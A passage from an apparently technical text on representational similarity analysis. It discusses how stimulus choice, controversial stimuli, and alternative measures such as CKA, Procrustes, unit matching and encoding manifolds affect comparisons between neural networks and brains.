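Adding one picture, the horse, was enough to tell system C from system A, and adding one direction separated frequency 1 from frequency 5. We knew the rival functions in those examples, so we could easily see where they would differ. An experimenter who compares networks with a brain area usually has several complicated candidates and no obvious test. The experimenter can vary suspected confounds independently, or have a computer search for stimuli on which the candidates differ.

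### Crossing the features

A factorial design combines every level of one feature with every level of another. The second set of coloured patches was a small example, with two hues at two levels of brightness, and it lowered the RSA score between the two colour systems from 1 to 0.43.

Crossing two features leaves their RDMs negatively correlated. Suppose each feature has k levels, the set has one stimulus for each of the k² combinations, and each feature's RDM is 0 for pairs that share a level and 1 for pairs that don't. The correlation between the two RDMs is −1/k, or −0.5 for two levels and −0.1 for ten, because two different stimuli that share a level of one feature always differ in the other. A negative correlation at least does not make systems that respond to different features look alike.

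Carlin and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*, studied how the brain represents faces. They drew their stimuli from a face space, in which each face is a point and the average face is at the origin. A face's distance from the origin corresponds to how distinctive it looks, and its direction mainly to whose face it is. They crossed three distances, four directions and two viewpoints to make 24 animated faces. Each of the ten participants saw faces from a different slice through the space, so the results did not depend on one particular set.

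Because distance and direction varied independently, the researchers could estimate their effects separately. In every participant, moving a face away from the average changed the brain's response patterns more than an equally large move that kept its distinctiveness the same.

The design did not settle which model was right. In the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, the best face-space model did about as well as one that applied Gabor filters, which detect edges and stripes, to the images. Low-level image features usually change with a face's position in face space, so crossing distance with direction does not separate the effects of position from those of image features. The two models still performed alike after the researchers equalised some basic image properties.

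A factorial design removes only the confounds that the experimenter has thought of and can vary independently. The number of stimuli also grows quickly with the number of features, from 125 for three features with five levels each to 3,125 for five such features. The levels must also be close enough together. Four directions spaced 90° apart sample the circle evenly, but they cannot distinguish frequency 1 from frequency 5.

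### Scoring a stimulus set before the experiment

Models often make similar predictions for reasons nobody can identify. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), for example, reports that a broad range of vision models matched fMRI responses to natural videos about equally well. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, proposed a way to distinguish such models without first identifying why their predictions are similar. Controversial stimuli are inputs for which rival models make different predictions. Earlier studies searched for images that networks label differently. The new method suits RSA experiments because it searches for sets of stimuli for which the models predict different dissimilarities.

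The search requires a measure of how good a stimulus set is. Golan and colleagues treat each model in turn as the true one and calculate how far it would beat its closest rival:

$$U(\xi)=\sum_m p(m)\,f\Big(\psi(\tilde y^{m},\hat y^{m})-\max_{m'\neq m}\psi(\tilde y^{m},\hat y^{m'})\Big)$$

Here ξ is the stimulus set, and p(m) is the probability, before the experiment, that model m is the best one. Without earlier evidence, all models get the same probability. The list ỹ<sup>m</sup> stands in for the data and holds the dissimilarities that model m gives for the set. The list ŷ<sup>m</sup> comes from a second copy of the same network, trained from different starting weights. The function ψ measures how well one list predicts another, usually as a correlation. For RDMs from brain imaging, the researchers recommend whitened measures, which account for pairs that share a stimulus.

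The first ψ is the score the right model would get, and the second is the highest score a wrong model would get. If both lists for model m came from one copy, the first score would always be 1, and the search could exploit quirks of a single training run. The formula uses the maximum over the rivals, not their average, because one strong rival is enough to cause a wrong choice.

The function f(x) = −e<sup>−10x</sup> gives the most weight to the worst confusions. Suppose there are two models. On one stimulus set, each model leads by 0.1 when it is true. On another set, the first model leads by 0.5 when it is true, but the second trails by 0.1 when it is true. The average lead is larger on the second set (0.2 against 0.1), but an experimenter who used that set would choose the wrong model whenever the second model was true. With f, the first set has a utility of −0.37 and the second −1.36,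 so the search selects the first set. In simulations, the true model was easier to recover from sets optimised with this f than from sets optimised for the average lead.

### Treating the layer as unknown

Networks have many layers, and the experimenter rarely knows in advance which one should match the data. Six networks with 16 layers each give 96 possible representations. If the experimenter treated all 96 as separate models, much of the search for stimuli would go toward separating neighbouring layers of the same network, which usually respond alike.

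Golan and colleagues instead treat the layer as a nuisance parameter, an unknown that affects the data but is not the object of the study. Each layer of each network generates the simulated data in turn. The lead is the score of the best-matching layer in the second copy of that network, minus the score of the best-matching layer in any rival network. The utility therefore falls when a layer is mistaken for one in another network, but not when it is mistaken for a different layer of the same network.

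### Making the faces

The researchers applied the method to faces from the Basel Face Model, a program that builds a three-dimensional face from 199 numbers for shape and 199 for texture. A set had 144 faces in 72 pairs, so the search adjusted more than 57,000 numbers.

The search began with random faces. A renderer turned the numbers describing each face into an image, and two copies of each network processed the images. Because the renderer and the networks are differentiable, the computer could calculate how a small change to each number would change the utility. It then moved all the numbers slightly in the direction that raised the utility, and repeated this until the utility stopped improving or 1,000 steps had passed. To keep the faces plausible, each number had to stay within two standard deviations of the average face. During the search, ψ was Pearson's correlation, because a rank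 correlation does not change smoothly as the faces change.

This procedure finds a good set but not necessarily the best one, and a different random start produces different faces. The candidate models have to be differentiable, but the brain or person they are meant to explain does not. For non-differentiable models, Golan and colleagues suggest an evolutionary search.

### Six networks and three sets of faces

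Their experiment compared six networks with the VGG-16 architecture that had learned different tasks. One classified objects in photographs. Two identified people, one from photographs of faces and the other from synthetic faces. Two were autoencoders, one for photographs and one for synthetic faces. The last did inverse rendering, which means it took a synthetic image and recovered the numbers that had produced the face, its pose and its lighting.

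Ninety people took part, thirty for each of three stimulus sets. On each trial, participants arranged six pairs of faces by how different the two faces in each pair looked. The random set contained faces drawn from the Basel model. In the systematic set, each trial had one pair of identical faces, one pair as different as the limits allowed, and four pairs spread evenly between these extremes. The controversial set came from the search. The researchers correlated participants' rankings with each network's predictions. For each participant, they used the network layer that best predicted the rankings of the other 29 people in the group.

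On the random and systematic sets, no network predicted people's rankings significantly better than all the others. On the controversial set, the inverse-rendering network predicted the rankings better than all five others. It did so again with thirty new participants and a second controversial set, found by starting the search from different random faces.

A high score on the systematic set can mislead. The set's wide range of differences made people's rankings very reliable, and all six networks came close to the noise ceiling. An experimenter who tested only one network could have concluded that it was an excellent model of human face perception.

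Golan and colleagues acknowledge that the inverse-rendering network had an advantage because it had learned to invert the face generator that produced the stimuli. The significance tests compared participants who had all seen the same faces, so the tests did not account for variation between stimulus sets. The second controversial set partly addressed this problem, but its faces came from the same generator.

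### A larger test with three kinds of face

In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the same six combinations of task and training images, using 72 stimulus sets and 864 participants. Each set showed one of three kinds of face: synthetic faces seen from the front, synthetic faces with the head turned, or photorealistic faces from the image generator StyleGAN3. Each kind had twelve random and twelve controversial sets, and a separate group of twelve people judged each set.

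| Kind of face | Best networks on random sets | Best networks on controversial sets |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, from the front | No significant differences | Inverse rendering; object classification; face identification and autoencoding, both trained on photographs |
| Synthetic, heads turned | Inverse rendering; autoencoding trained on photographs; face identification trained on synthetic faces | Inverse rendering; autoencoding trained on photographs |
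| Photorealistic | Face identification trained on photographs | Face identification trained on photographs; object classification |

The 2022 result only partly held up. On controversial frontal faces, inverse rendering still scored highest, but not significantly higher than three of its rivals. Its earlier advantage over all five rivals may have depended on the particular stimulus sets, or on differences in how the two studies trained and tested the networks.

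As part of a factorial design, the two heads in every pair faced directions 45° apart, so two images of the same person differed in many pixels. Turning the heads separated some of the networks even on random faces, and optimising the faces increased the differences. The gap in transformed correlations between inverse rendering and the autoencoder for synthetic faces grew from 0.07 on random turned faces to 0.31 on controversial ones.

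The controversial sets also made it clearer that every candidate was wrong. On frontal faces, the best network was 0.14 below the noise ceiling for random sets and 0.25 below it for controversial sets, on the same scale. Knowing that every model on an experimenter's list is inadequate can be more useful than knowing which one ranks first.

No network performed best on every kind of face. The inverse-rendering network did well on the synthetic faces it had learned from, and the network that identified people from photographs did best on photorealistic faces. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that similarity between training and test images may explain some of these differences, since they tested only one network for each combination of task and training images. When they pooled all the conditions, the networks for inverse rendering, object classification and identification from photographs tied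 for best.

The study's p-values may also be somewhat too small, because its statistical analysis allowed scores to differ across participants and trials but did not allow the difference between two networks to vary across stimulus sets. More complex versions, including ones that let the networks' effects vary, failed to converge or gave unstable results.

### Small changes to a single image

Controversial sets of faces separate models by the dissimilarities between whole images. Two models can agree on these dissimilarities and still differ in which small changes to an image affect them most. To find such changes, Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, start from one photograph and look for two faint patterns to add to it. For each model, they calculate the ratio between its sensitivity to one pattern and its sensitivity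 to the other. They choose the two patterns that make the logarithm of this ratio vary most across the models.

A person can then judge which of the two patterns is easier to see, a much simpler task than rating hundreds of images. Four models of early vision gave nearly the same ratio for random patterns but very different ratios for the optimised ones. Feather and colleagues inspected the images themselves and judged two of the models closest to human vision. They did not run an experiment with participants, so they have shown that the method can separate models, but not yet which of them human vision resembles.

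### Rivals missing from the list

A controversial set separates the models the experimenter included in the search, but it may not separate others. On the circle, two directions best distinguish frequency 1 from frequency 5 when they are about 35° apart, where the inner products are cos 35° = 0.82 for frequency 1 and cos 175° = −1.00 for frequency 5. At the same separation, frequency 9 has an inner product of 0.71, close to the value for frequency 1. If the true frequency were 9, an experimenter who considered only 1 and 5 would choose 1 with great confidence.

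Adding frequency 9 to the list changes which pair to choose. Two directions 20° apart have inner products of 0.94, −0.17 and −1.00 for frequencies 1, 5 and 9, so they separate all three. But frequencies 17 and 19 give exactly the same inner product as frequency 1.

The experimenter can sometimes notice that a rival is missing from the list. If the true frequency were 9, then with several separations frequency 1 would fit some of the inner products badly and score below the noise ceiling. The search does not guarantee such a misfit, because it only makes the listed models disagree.

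No choice of stimuli can make RSA separate two functions if RSA is invariant to the difference between them. A search for stimuli that separate OR from NOR would therefore never raise the utility above its value for a tie.

### Which stimuli, and how many?

Most experimenters do not optimise their stimuli. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how much an ordinary selection of stimuli can affect a conclusion. They studied vowels because phoneticians know how vowels are arranged acoustically. Each vowel has a position in a plane given by its first two formants, the lowest resonances of the vocal tract. Standard software can measure these from a recording without using any of the models under test.

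The study used recordings in fifteen languages and 27 representations, including trained speech networks, untrained networks and simple summaries of the sound spectrum. For each representation, the researchers averaged the responses to all instances of a vowel, so each row of the response matrix represented a vowel category instead of a single sound. They computed the RSA score by comparing the resulting RDM with the distances between the vowels' formants.

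They then examined the gap in score between a trained speech network and a spectral summary. They used English because it had the most vowel categories, 28, and drew 500 random subsets of its vowels at each of several sizes.

| Vowels compared | Average gap | Standard deviation across subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 |
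| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 | 0.059 | – |

If two experimenters each picked five vowels at random, the gaps they reported would differ by 0.146 on average, more than the effect of 0.0545 they were trying to measure. Increasing the number of vowels from five to 28 changed the average gap by 0.005.

The number of categories an experimenter compares matters because a real study has only one subset, and its result varies much less when the subset is large. Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that only the choice of categories matters, which is true of the average gap. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, about 35% of experimenters with five vowels would find that the spectral summary beat the speech network, compared with fewer than 1% of those with twenty. Part of this improvement is automatic, because any two sets of twenty vowels out of 28 share at least twelve.

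Using more stimuli therefore helps if they are a fair sample of the population that the conclusion is about. Adding more stimuli of the same kind to an unrepresentative set makes the result less variable but leaves it biased.

Model rankings were also unstable for small sets. The researchers ranked the sixteen trained and spectral representations on each of two random subsets of English vowels and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.31 with five vowels, 0.84 with fourteen and 0.92 with twenty. Rankings by RSA and by Procrustes on English vowels had a correlation of 0.64, so the choice of vowels affected the ranking more than the choice of measure with five vowels, but less with fourteen or more. Five is a realistic number because Spanish has only five vowel categories in this study.

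An experimenter cannot easily recognise a misleading subset in advance. Four statistics describing how well a subset covered the vowel plane explained only about 10% of the variation in the gap. Restricting the subsets to a spread found in real languages reduced the standard deviation for five vowels from 0.144 to 0.113, which is still twice the size of the effect.

Grouping the stimuli differently can also change the result of a comparison. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English vowels into twelve broader categories, the scores of the six weakest representations rose by 0.12 on average, and those of the six strongest by only 0.03. The advantage of a strong speech network over its untrained counterparts fell from 0.32 to 0.22. Vision researchers make a similar choice when they average responses within categories such as faces or tools.

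These results on selection and merging come from English alone, and the effects may differ in size for photographs or sentences. The study's main strength is that its reference did not depend on any of the models. In most comparisons with brains, researchers can see that changing the stimulus set changes the answer, as Han and colleagues did with textures and photographs, but they cannot tell which answer is right.

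### Do similarity scores carry over to other images?

Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, examined a related problem for vision networks on a much larger scale. They calculated CKA for all 2,016 pairs of 64 networks on each of 23 image collections, then checked whether the pairs that were most alike on one collection were also most alike on another.

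The correlation between scores on two collections averaged 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124), so scores on one collection account for a little over half of the variation in scores on another. Agreement was strong between varied collections of natural images but much weaker for photographs of aircraft and for two sets of medical images. Small samples are unlikely to be the main cause of the weaker agreement, since Ciernik and colleagues found that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate CKA accurately even for a collection as large as ImageNet.

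Consistency also depended on how the networks had learned, but architecture made little difference. Consistency was highest among self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, and lowest when one network had learned from labelled images and the other from captioned images. This may be because labels and captions teach a network particular categories, and the resulting features may suit only images that contain those categories.

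The relationship between similarity and function also changed with the images. On collections from a single domain, such as flowers, pairs of networks with high CKA usually had similar accuracy, and pairs of accurate networks seldom had low CKA. On ImageNet, many pairs of highly accurate networks had low CKA. Networks may be able to classify varied photographs in several ways, but may need particular features to tell similar flowers apart. A CKA score that indicates similar accuracy on one collection may therefore be weak evidence of it on another.

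### A procedure for choosing a set

The experimenter should begin by listing the rival functions that would change the conclusion if true. For a study of object recognition, the list should include the networks under test, a model based on pixels, one based on texture and one that encodes only the category of each image. Any of the last three could plausibly explain a high score. Each network on the list needs at least two copies, trained from different starting weights, so that the experimenter does not mistake chance differences between copies for differences between models.

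The next step is to simulate model recovery with the planned number of stimuli and a realistic amount of noise, which a pilot study can estimate. Suppose the candidates on the circle are frequencies 1, 5 and 9. The experimenter measures the inner product for one pair of directions and chooses the frequency whose prediction is closest. With normally distributed noise, the recovery accuracy is as follows.

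| Separation of the pair | Noise with standard deviation 0.5 | Noise with standard deviation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 33% | 33% |
| 35° | 67% | 73% |
| 20° | 78% | 96% |

Halving the noise takes four times as many measurements. This doesn't help with the pair 90° apart, because all three frequencies predict an inner product of 0 and the experimenter can only guess. It helps a little with the pair that best separates frequency 1 from frequency 5, and a great deal only with the pair that separates all three. Running a simulation like this before the experiment shows whether to spend the budget on more measurements or on better stimuli.

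If recovery is poor, the experimenter can optimise the set by gradient search or by choosing from a large pool of existing stimuli. The simulation that checks the result should use copies of the models that were not used in the search. Guo and colleagues kept a third copy of each network for this check. They generated 36 candidate sets for each kind of face, removed those with unnatural images, and kept twelve based on recovery accuracy. They chose the sets before collecting any human judgements, so the selection could not favour a model that happened to fit the participants.

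The experimenter should then test the conclusion on a second, independent set. Repeating the search from a new random start checks whether the result depended on one lucky set, but it would not have revealed that inverse rendering loses its lead on photorealistic faces. Using a second generator or a different collection of images is a harder test. A random sample from the population of interest is also worth including, because optimised sets exaggerate the differences between models. Golan and colleagues therefore advise using scores on optimised sets to compare models, not to measure how good each model is.

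The final report should list every stimulus or category, since no summary statistic can replace the list, and explain how the experimenter generated, grouped and discarded stimuli. Discarding stimuli can change the results. In the vowel study, the spectral summary beat the speech network in Polish by 0.047 when the researchers kept every vowel, but by only 0.002 when they left out vowels shorter than a tenth of a second.

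## Other measures computed from the same recorded responses

Two systems can have the same RDM but different responses, because an RDM leaves out which units responded to each stimulus and, usually, when they responded. An experimenter who cannot add stimuli may still be able to separate such systems with a measure that keeps some of this information. Systems A and C respond identically to the dog, the cat, the car and the cup, so any measure of these responses gives the same result for both, and only a new stimulus can separate them.

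Frequencies 1 and 3 on the circle have the same RDM for four directions 90° apart, but the systems differ when compared unit by unit, because the second unit's responses to 90° and 270° have opposite signs. However, a system with frequency 1 whose second unit responds with −sin θ instead of sin θ gives the same four pairs of responses as the system with frequency 3, so the experimenter could not tell from these responses whether the frequency differs or only the sign of one unit.

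*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a 2023 survey by Klabunde and colleagues, lists more than thirty measures and classifies them by which changes to the responses leave their values unchanged. The table classifies the main alternatives to RSA in the same way.

| Measure | What it compares | Changes it ignores | Can it separate systems with equal RDMs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | One system's responses with predictions from the other's | Any invertible linear change to the predicting system | No |
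| Canonical correlation | Best-correlated weighted sums of units | Any invertible linear change to either system | No |
| Procrustes distance | Responses after the best rotation | Shifts, rotations and reflections | No |
| Topological RSA | RDMs with small and large distances flattened | Everything RSA ignores, and more | No |
| Unit matching | Individual units | The order of the units and the strength of each | Yes |
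| Encoding manifolds | Distances between units | The order of the units and of the stimuli | Yes |
| Dynamical similarity analysis | Rules for how activity changes over time | Rotations and reflections | Yes, if the recordings follow responses over time |

### Regression and rotation

Linear regression predicts each unit of one system from a weighted sum of the other system's units. If X holds the responses to be predicted and Y those of the predicting system, with columns centred, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

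$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_B\lVert X-YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

The score depends on which system is used to predict the other. If one system encodes red and green and another encodes only red, the first explains all the variance in the second, but the second explains half the variance in the first if the two colours vary independently and equally. Canonical correlation analysis treats the systems symmetrically. It finds a weighted sum of the units in each system so that the two sums correlate as highly as possible, then repeats this with new sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

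Regression is useful when RSA scores are low for reasons unrelated to function. The two colour networks that tripled different units had an RSA score of 0.22, but regression predicts either one's responses perfectly from the other's. Because regression ignores this kind of rescaling, it also discards information about which features are strong. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different starting weights develop similar directions of large variance. A measure that ignores every invertible linear change, such as canonical correlation, gives two networks the same score whether they match only in these directions or only in directions of small variance.

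The Procrustes distance aligns two systems' responses using only a rotation or reflection, so it keeps the relative strength of different directions. Two systems have the same Euclidean RDM exactly when their Procrustes distance is zero (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023, *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*). Equal RDMs also imply that a linear map plus a constant turns one system's responses to the tested stimuli into the other's, so regression and canonical correlation cannot separate these systems either.

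These measures can still distinguish systems with a perfect RSA score if their RDMs are not equal. In the earlier example, one system responds to two features with 2b<sub>1</sub> and b<sub>2</sub>, and the other with 10b<sub>1</sub> and b<sub>2</sub>. On the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), their rank-based RSA score is 1, but their linear CKA is 0.98 and their Procrustes similarity is 0.95. Regression gives a perfect score, because multiplying the first unit's response by five turns the first system into the second.

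Procrustes similarity and CKA use the same information but weight it differently:

$$\text{Procrustes similarity}=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F}$$

The nuclear norm, ‖·‖<sub>*</sub>, is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which measure how much the systems vary together along matched directions. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squares of these values, so it gives strong directions more weight. Deleting many weak directions therefore lowered Procrustes similarity to 0.71 but left CKA at 0.99.

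Harvey, Larsen and Williams proved that Procrustes similarity equals the normalised Bures similarity, a measure from quantum information theory. The Bures measure uses only the two centred similarity matrices, so an experimenter can calculate Procrustes similarity without finding the rotation. They also derived limits on how far Procrustes similarity can differ from CKA. If each system's responses vary along ten axes and CKA is 0.5, Procrustes similarity can be anywhere from 0.22 to 1. In their simulations, the two scores sometimes differed by a factor of two or three, so researchers cannot substitute one for the other.

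### RSA, CKA and linear readouts

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes RSA and linear CKA as closely related comparisons of XXᵀ with YYᵀ. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that the two are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. A later version, *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (2025), states the conditions: the RDMs must contain squared Euclidean distances, their rows and columns must be centred, and the score must be the cosine between the centred matrices.

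The proof starts with the squared distance D<sub>ij</sub> = K<sub>ii</sub> + K<sub>jj</sub> − 2K<sub>ij</sub>. Subtracting row and column averages removes the first two terms, because the first is constant along each row and the second along each column. This leaves −2 times the centred similarity matrix. The factor of −2 appears in both systems, so it cancels in the cosine, which therefore equals linear CKA.

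Without the centring, the scores can differ greatly. Suppose one system has a single unit that responds to three stimuli with 1, −1 and 0, and another has a single unit that responds with 1, 1 and −2. The squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 in the first system and 0, 9 and 9 in the second. CKA is 0, the cosine between the uncentred RDMs is 0.33, and the Pearson correlation between the lists of distances is −1. Williams notes that for three stimuli in a plane, the uncentred cosine is always at least 1/3, so even a complete mismatch gets a positive score. The equivalence does not cover rank correlations, which many RSA studies use.

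CKA can also be understood as a comparison of linear readouts. In their work on decodable information, Harvey and colleagues take the product of the two systems' readout outputs, average it over random, uncorrelated targets, and normalise it. The result is linear CKA if training the readouts penalises large weights, and the average squared canonical correlation if it penalises large outputs. A penalty on weights favours directions in which the system varies a lot, since small weights are enough to read them out, and a penalty on outputs removes this advantage. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* similarly argues that the changes a measure ignores implicitly determine which kinds of readout it compares.

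An average over all targets can hide disagreement about one that matters. Systems A and B have a CKA of 0.95. If we train readouts of this kind on particular targets, the cosine between the two systems' outputs is 0.99 for a readout that separates the animals from the objects, but 0.79 for one that separates the dog from the cat. The distinction between animals and objects produces much larger outputs, so it affects CKA more. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing systems on fixed targets relevant to the research question. For a hypothesis about a particular function, this seems more useful than another general-purpose score, though it requires knowing the target and still covers only the tested stimuli.

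They also proved that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between readouts, but that the reverse holds only if the two similarity matrices differ along few dimensions. Suppose the similarity matrices are scaled so that each one's diagonal sums to 1, and the average squared difference between readouts is 0.01. The squared Procrustes distance, which can be at most 2, is then at most 0.14 if the participation ratio of the difference between the matrices is 2, but can be as high as 0.71 if the ratio is 50. Procrustes is therefore the stricter test when systems differ slightly in many directions.

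### Keeping less of the geometry

Topological RSA deliberately discards some of the information in an RDM. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, choose a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u. They replace distances below l with 0 and distances above u with 1, and rescale those in between:

$$\mathrm{GT}(d)=\frac{d-l}{u-l}\quad\text{for } l<d<u$$

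Topological RSA ignores differences among very small distances and among very large ones. The rationale is that very small distances mostly reflect noise, and that moving two stimuli further apart hardly matters once the system can distinguish them perfectly. The transformed distances mainly show which stimuli are neighbours. A related version measures the shortest path between two stimuli through a chain of neighbours. Williams showed that nonlinear CKA, which uses a similarity that levels off at large distances, is a form of topological RSA with centring.

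This transformation cannot distinguish systems with equal RDMs, but it can make a small, important difference easier to detect. In one of Lin and Kriegeskorte's examples, the responses to 40 stimuli lie along a figure of eight. In one version the curve crosses itself, and in another the two strands pass close together without touching. The two versions have nearly the same RDM. Where the curve crosses itself, two different stimuli evoke the same response, so no readout can tell them apart. Shortest paths reveal the crossing clearly because it shortens the path between many pairs of stimuli.

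Lin and Kriegeskorte tested whether the method helps with real data by identifying eight visual areas from fMRI responses to 62 images. For each of 24 people, they compared each area with the areas' averages across the other 23. Transformations that emphasised neighbours did not differ significantly in accuracy from those that preserved most of the geometry (p = 0.434). The best setting flattened the lowest 40% and the highest 35% of the distances, but other settings did about as well.

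They also identified layers across ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier. The two kinds of transformation performed similarly when noise was low, but preserving the geometry worked better when it was high. Much of the variation in distances was therefore unnecessary for telling these areas and layers apart. The results give little reason to expect topological RSA to choose better between models in general, although it suits theories that predict which stimuli are neighbours rather than their exact distances.

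### Matching individual units

Unit matching pairs each unit in one system with a unit in the other and averages the correlations between their responses. If the systems have different numbers of units, the experimenter can use soft matching, which *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) by Khosla and Williams introduced. Each unit divides its share of the match among several partners:

$$\max_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\mathrm{corr}(x_i,y_j)$$

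x<sub>i</sub> and y<sub>j</sub> are the responses of unit i in one system and unit j in the other. The weights P<sub>ij</sub> cannot be negative, and each unit in a system has the same total weight. When both systems have the same number of units, the measure reduces to the best one-to-one matching.

On the four directions, frequencies 1 and 3 have a matching score of 0, although RSA and CKA are both 1. Frequencies 1 and 5 have a matching score of 1 because their responses are identical. Matching also ignores the strength of each unit, so the two colour networks that tripled different units get a perfect score.

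But unit matching can also distinguish between systems that do the same thing. A linear readout recovers the direction exactly from either of the earlier four-unit codes with offsets of 30° and 60°, but their best matching score on four stimuli 90° apart is only 0.75. This difference matters only if individual units have a special role in the computation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) points out that they need not have one in a linear network. Individual units matter more in a nonlinear network because it applies the nonlinearity to each unit separately.

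In brain recordings, a low matching score may mean only that the experimenter did not record a neuron's counterpart. Soft matching allows for different numbers of units but cannot recover units that were not recorded. An fMRI voxel also mixes the activity of many neurons, so a good match between voxels does not show that individual neurons match.

### Shared features in different mixtures

Two networks can represent the same features and still have poorly matched units if each unit mixes several features. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks do this to represent more features than they have units. Superposition works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) studies how superposition affects comparisons of representations.

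If each unit in one system represents a single feature, and each unit in the other mixes n independent features equally, the correlation between the best-matched units is 1/√n. With three features per unit, it is 0.58, even if both systems represent the same features.

Regression can undo some mixtures but not all. Suppose two systems each use two units to represent four features, only one of which is present at a time.

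| Feature present | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Either system's response is enough to identify which feature is present, but the best matching score is 0.5 and linear regression explains only half the variance. The RSA score is −0.5 because features that are opposite each other in one system are neighbours in the other. A nonlinear method could identify the feature from the first system's response, and a linear map could then use that feature to predict the second system's response perfectly.

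Longon and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for this first step. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a system's responses in a larger set of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers began with small networks trained to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 units. Networks with different starting weights mixed their shared features differently, and almost every unit had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network. Matching latents instead of units greatly raised the score for networks with 16 or 32 units but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because the 8-unit networks had few features in common.

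The researchers then compared pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. For a vision transformer, matching latents gave higher scores than matching units at both depths tested. For the convolutional network ResNet50, matching latents gave a higher score in a deep layer but a lower one in an intermediate layer. Regression also generally predicted the other network's units better from latents than from units. Predicting latents from latents usually worked worse, which the researchers attribute partly to errors in both autoencoders. Using latents also improved predictions of voxel responses in human visual cortex, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer.

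These results are good evidence that low matching or regression scores can hide shared features, especially in the small networks, where the features were known. The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check how those networks mix their features, and that an autoencoder might create useful new features instead of recovering existing ones. They also don't yet have a theory of how superposition affects regression or RSA, although the four-feature example shows that it can lower both scores.

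Training an autoencoder takes much more data than the comparison does. The researchers trained the autoencoders for the image classifiers on ImageNet's training images, but did not train one on brain responses because they had too few. An experimenter with 92 pictures could train an autoencoder on the artificial network's responses to other images and then apply it to the 92, but could not realistically train one for the brain area.

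### Encoding manifolds

An encoding manifold represents each unit as a point, whereas RSA treats each stimulus as a point. A unit's coordinates depend on its responses to the stimuli. For the dog, cat, car and cup, system A's first unit is the point (5, 4, 1, 1) and its second is (1, 1, 4, 2). Units that respond to similar stimuli are close together. In practice, researchers first reduce the responses to a smaller number of patterns, then build a map that preserves which units are neighbours. In the mouse retina, the method produces separate clusters that correspond to known cell types, while neurons in the primary visual cortex form a continuum.

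Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, argue that RSA and CKA miss this kind of organisation. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, some with an added penalty that pushed units with the same preferred digit towards similar responses. This penalty broke the encoding manifold into clusters. They trained 20 networks of each kind and compared both kinds with ordinary networks, using 800 units and 500 test images.

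They compared encoding manifolds with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which matches the points in two clouds so that distances within one cloud resemble distances within the other as closely as possible. They converted this distance to a similarity score with a maximum of 1.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
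| Gromov–Wasserstein | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the last difference was significant. The clustered networks also had more selective units and relied on more separate groups of units for different digits. Bertram and colleagues conclude that RSA and CKA cannot show whether two networks use the same internal circuits, and recommend comparing encoding manifolds as well.

The experiment shows that networks with very different unit organisation can have equally high RSA scores, but it is weaker evidence that RSA confused different functions. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5% of digits correctly. The main evidence of a difference in behaviour is that the clustered networks were less accurate on heavily blurred digits, averaging 28% against 32%. This difference was barely significant overall and not significant at any individual level of blur. Some of the other differences, such as more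 selective units, may be direct effects of the penalty. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty changed selectivity and connections at the same time as the manifold.

RSA was also somewhat sensitive to the change. As the penalty grew stronger, the RSA score with the ordinary network fell steadily, from 0.997 at the weakest setting reported to 0.897 at the strongest. The Gromov–Wasserstein score fell much further, from 0.970 to 0.284. At the intermediate strength used for the main comparison, the effect on RSA was too small to distinguish from the differences between training runs.

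More fundamentally, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares only the distances between units within each system. Shuffling one system's stimulus labels doesn't change those distances, so in principle it doesn't change the score either. On eight equally spaced directions, the units cos θ and sin θ are exactly as far apart as cos 5θ and sin 5θ. Comparing these distances would therefore treat frequencies 1 and 5 as the same, although linear CKA between them is 0. The measure can detect differences in organisation that RSA misses, but it cannot replace RSA as evidence about which stimuli evoke which responses.

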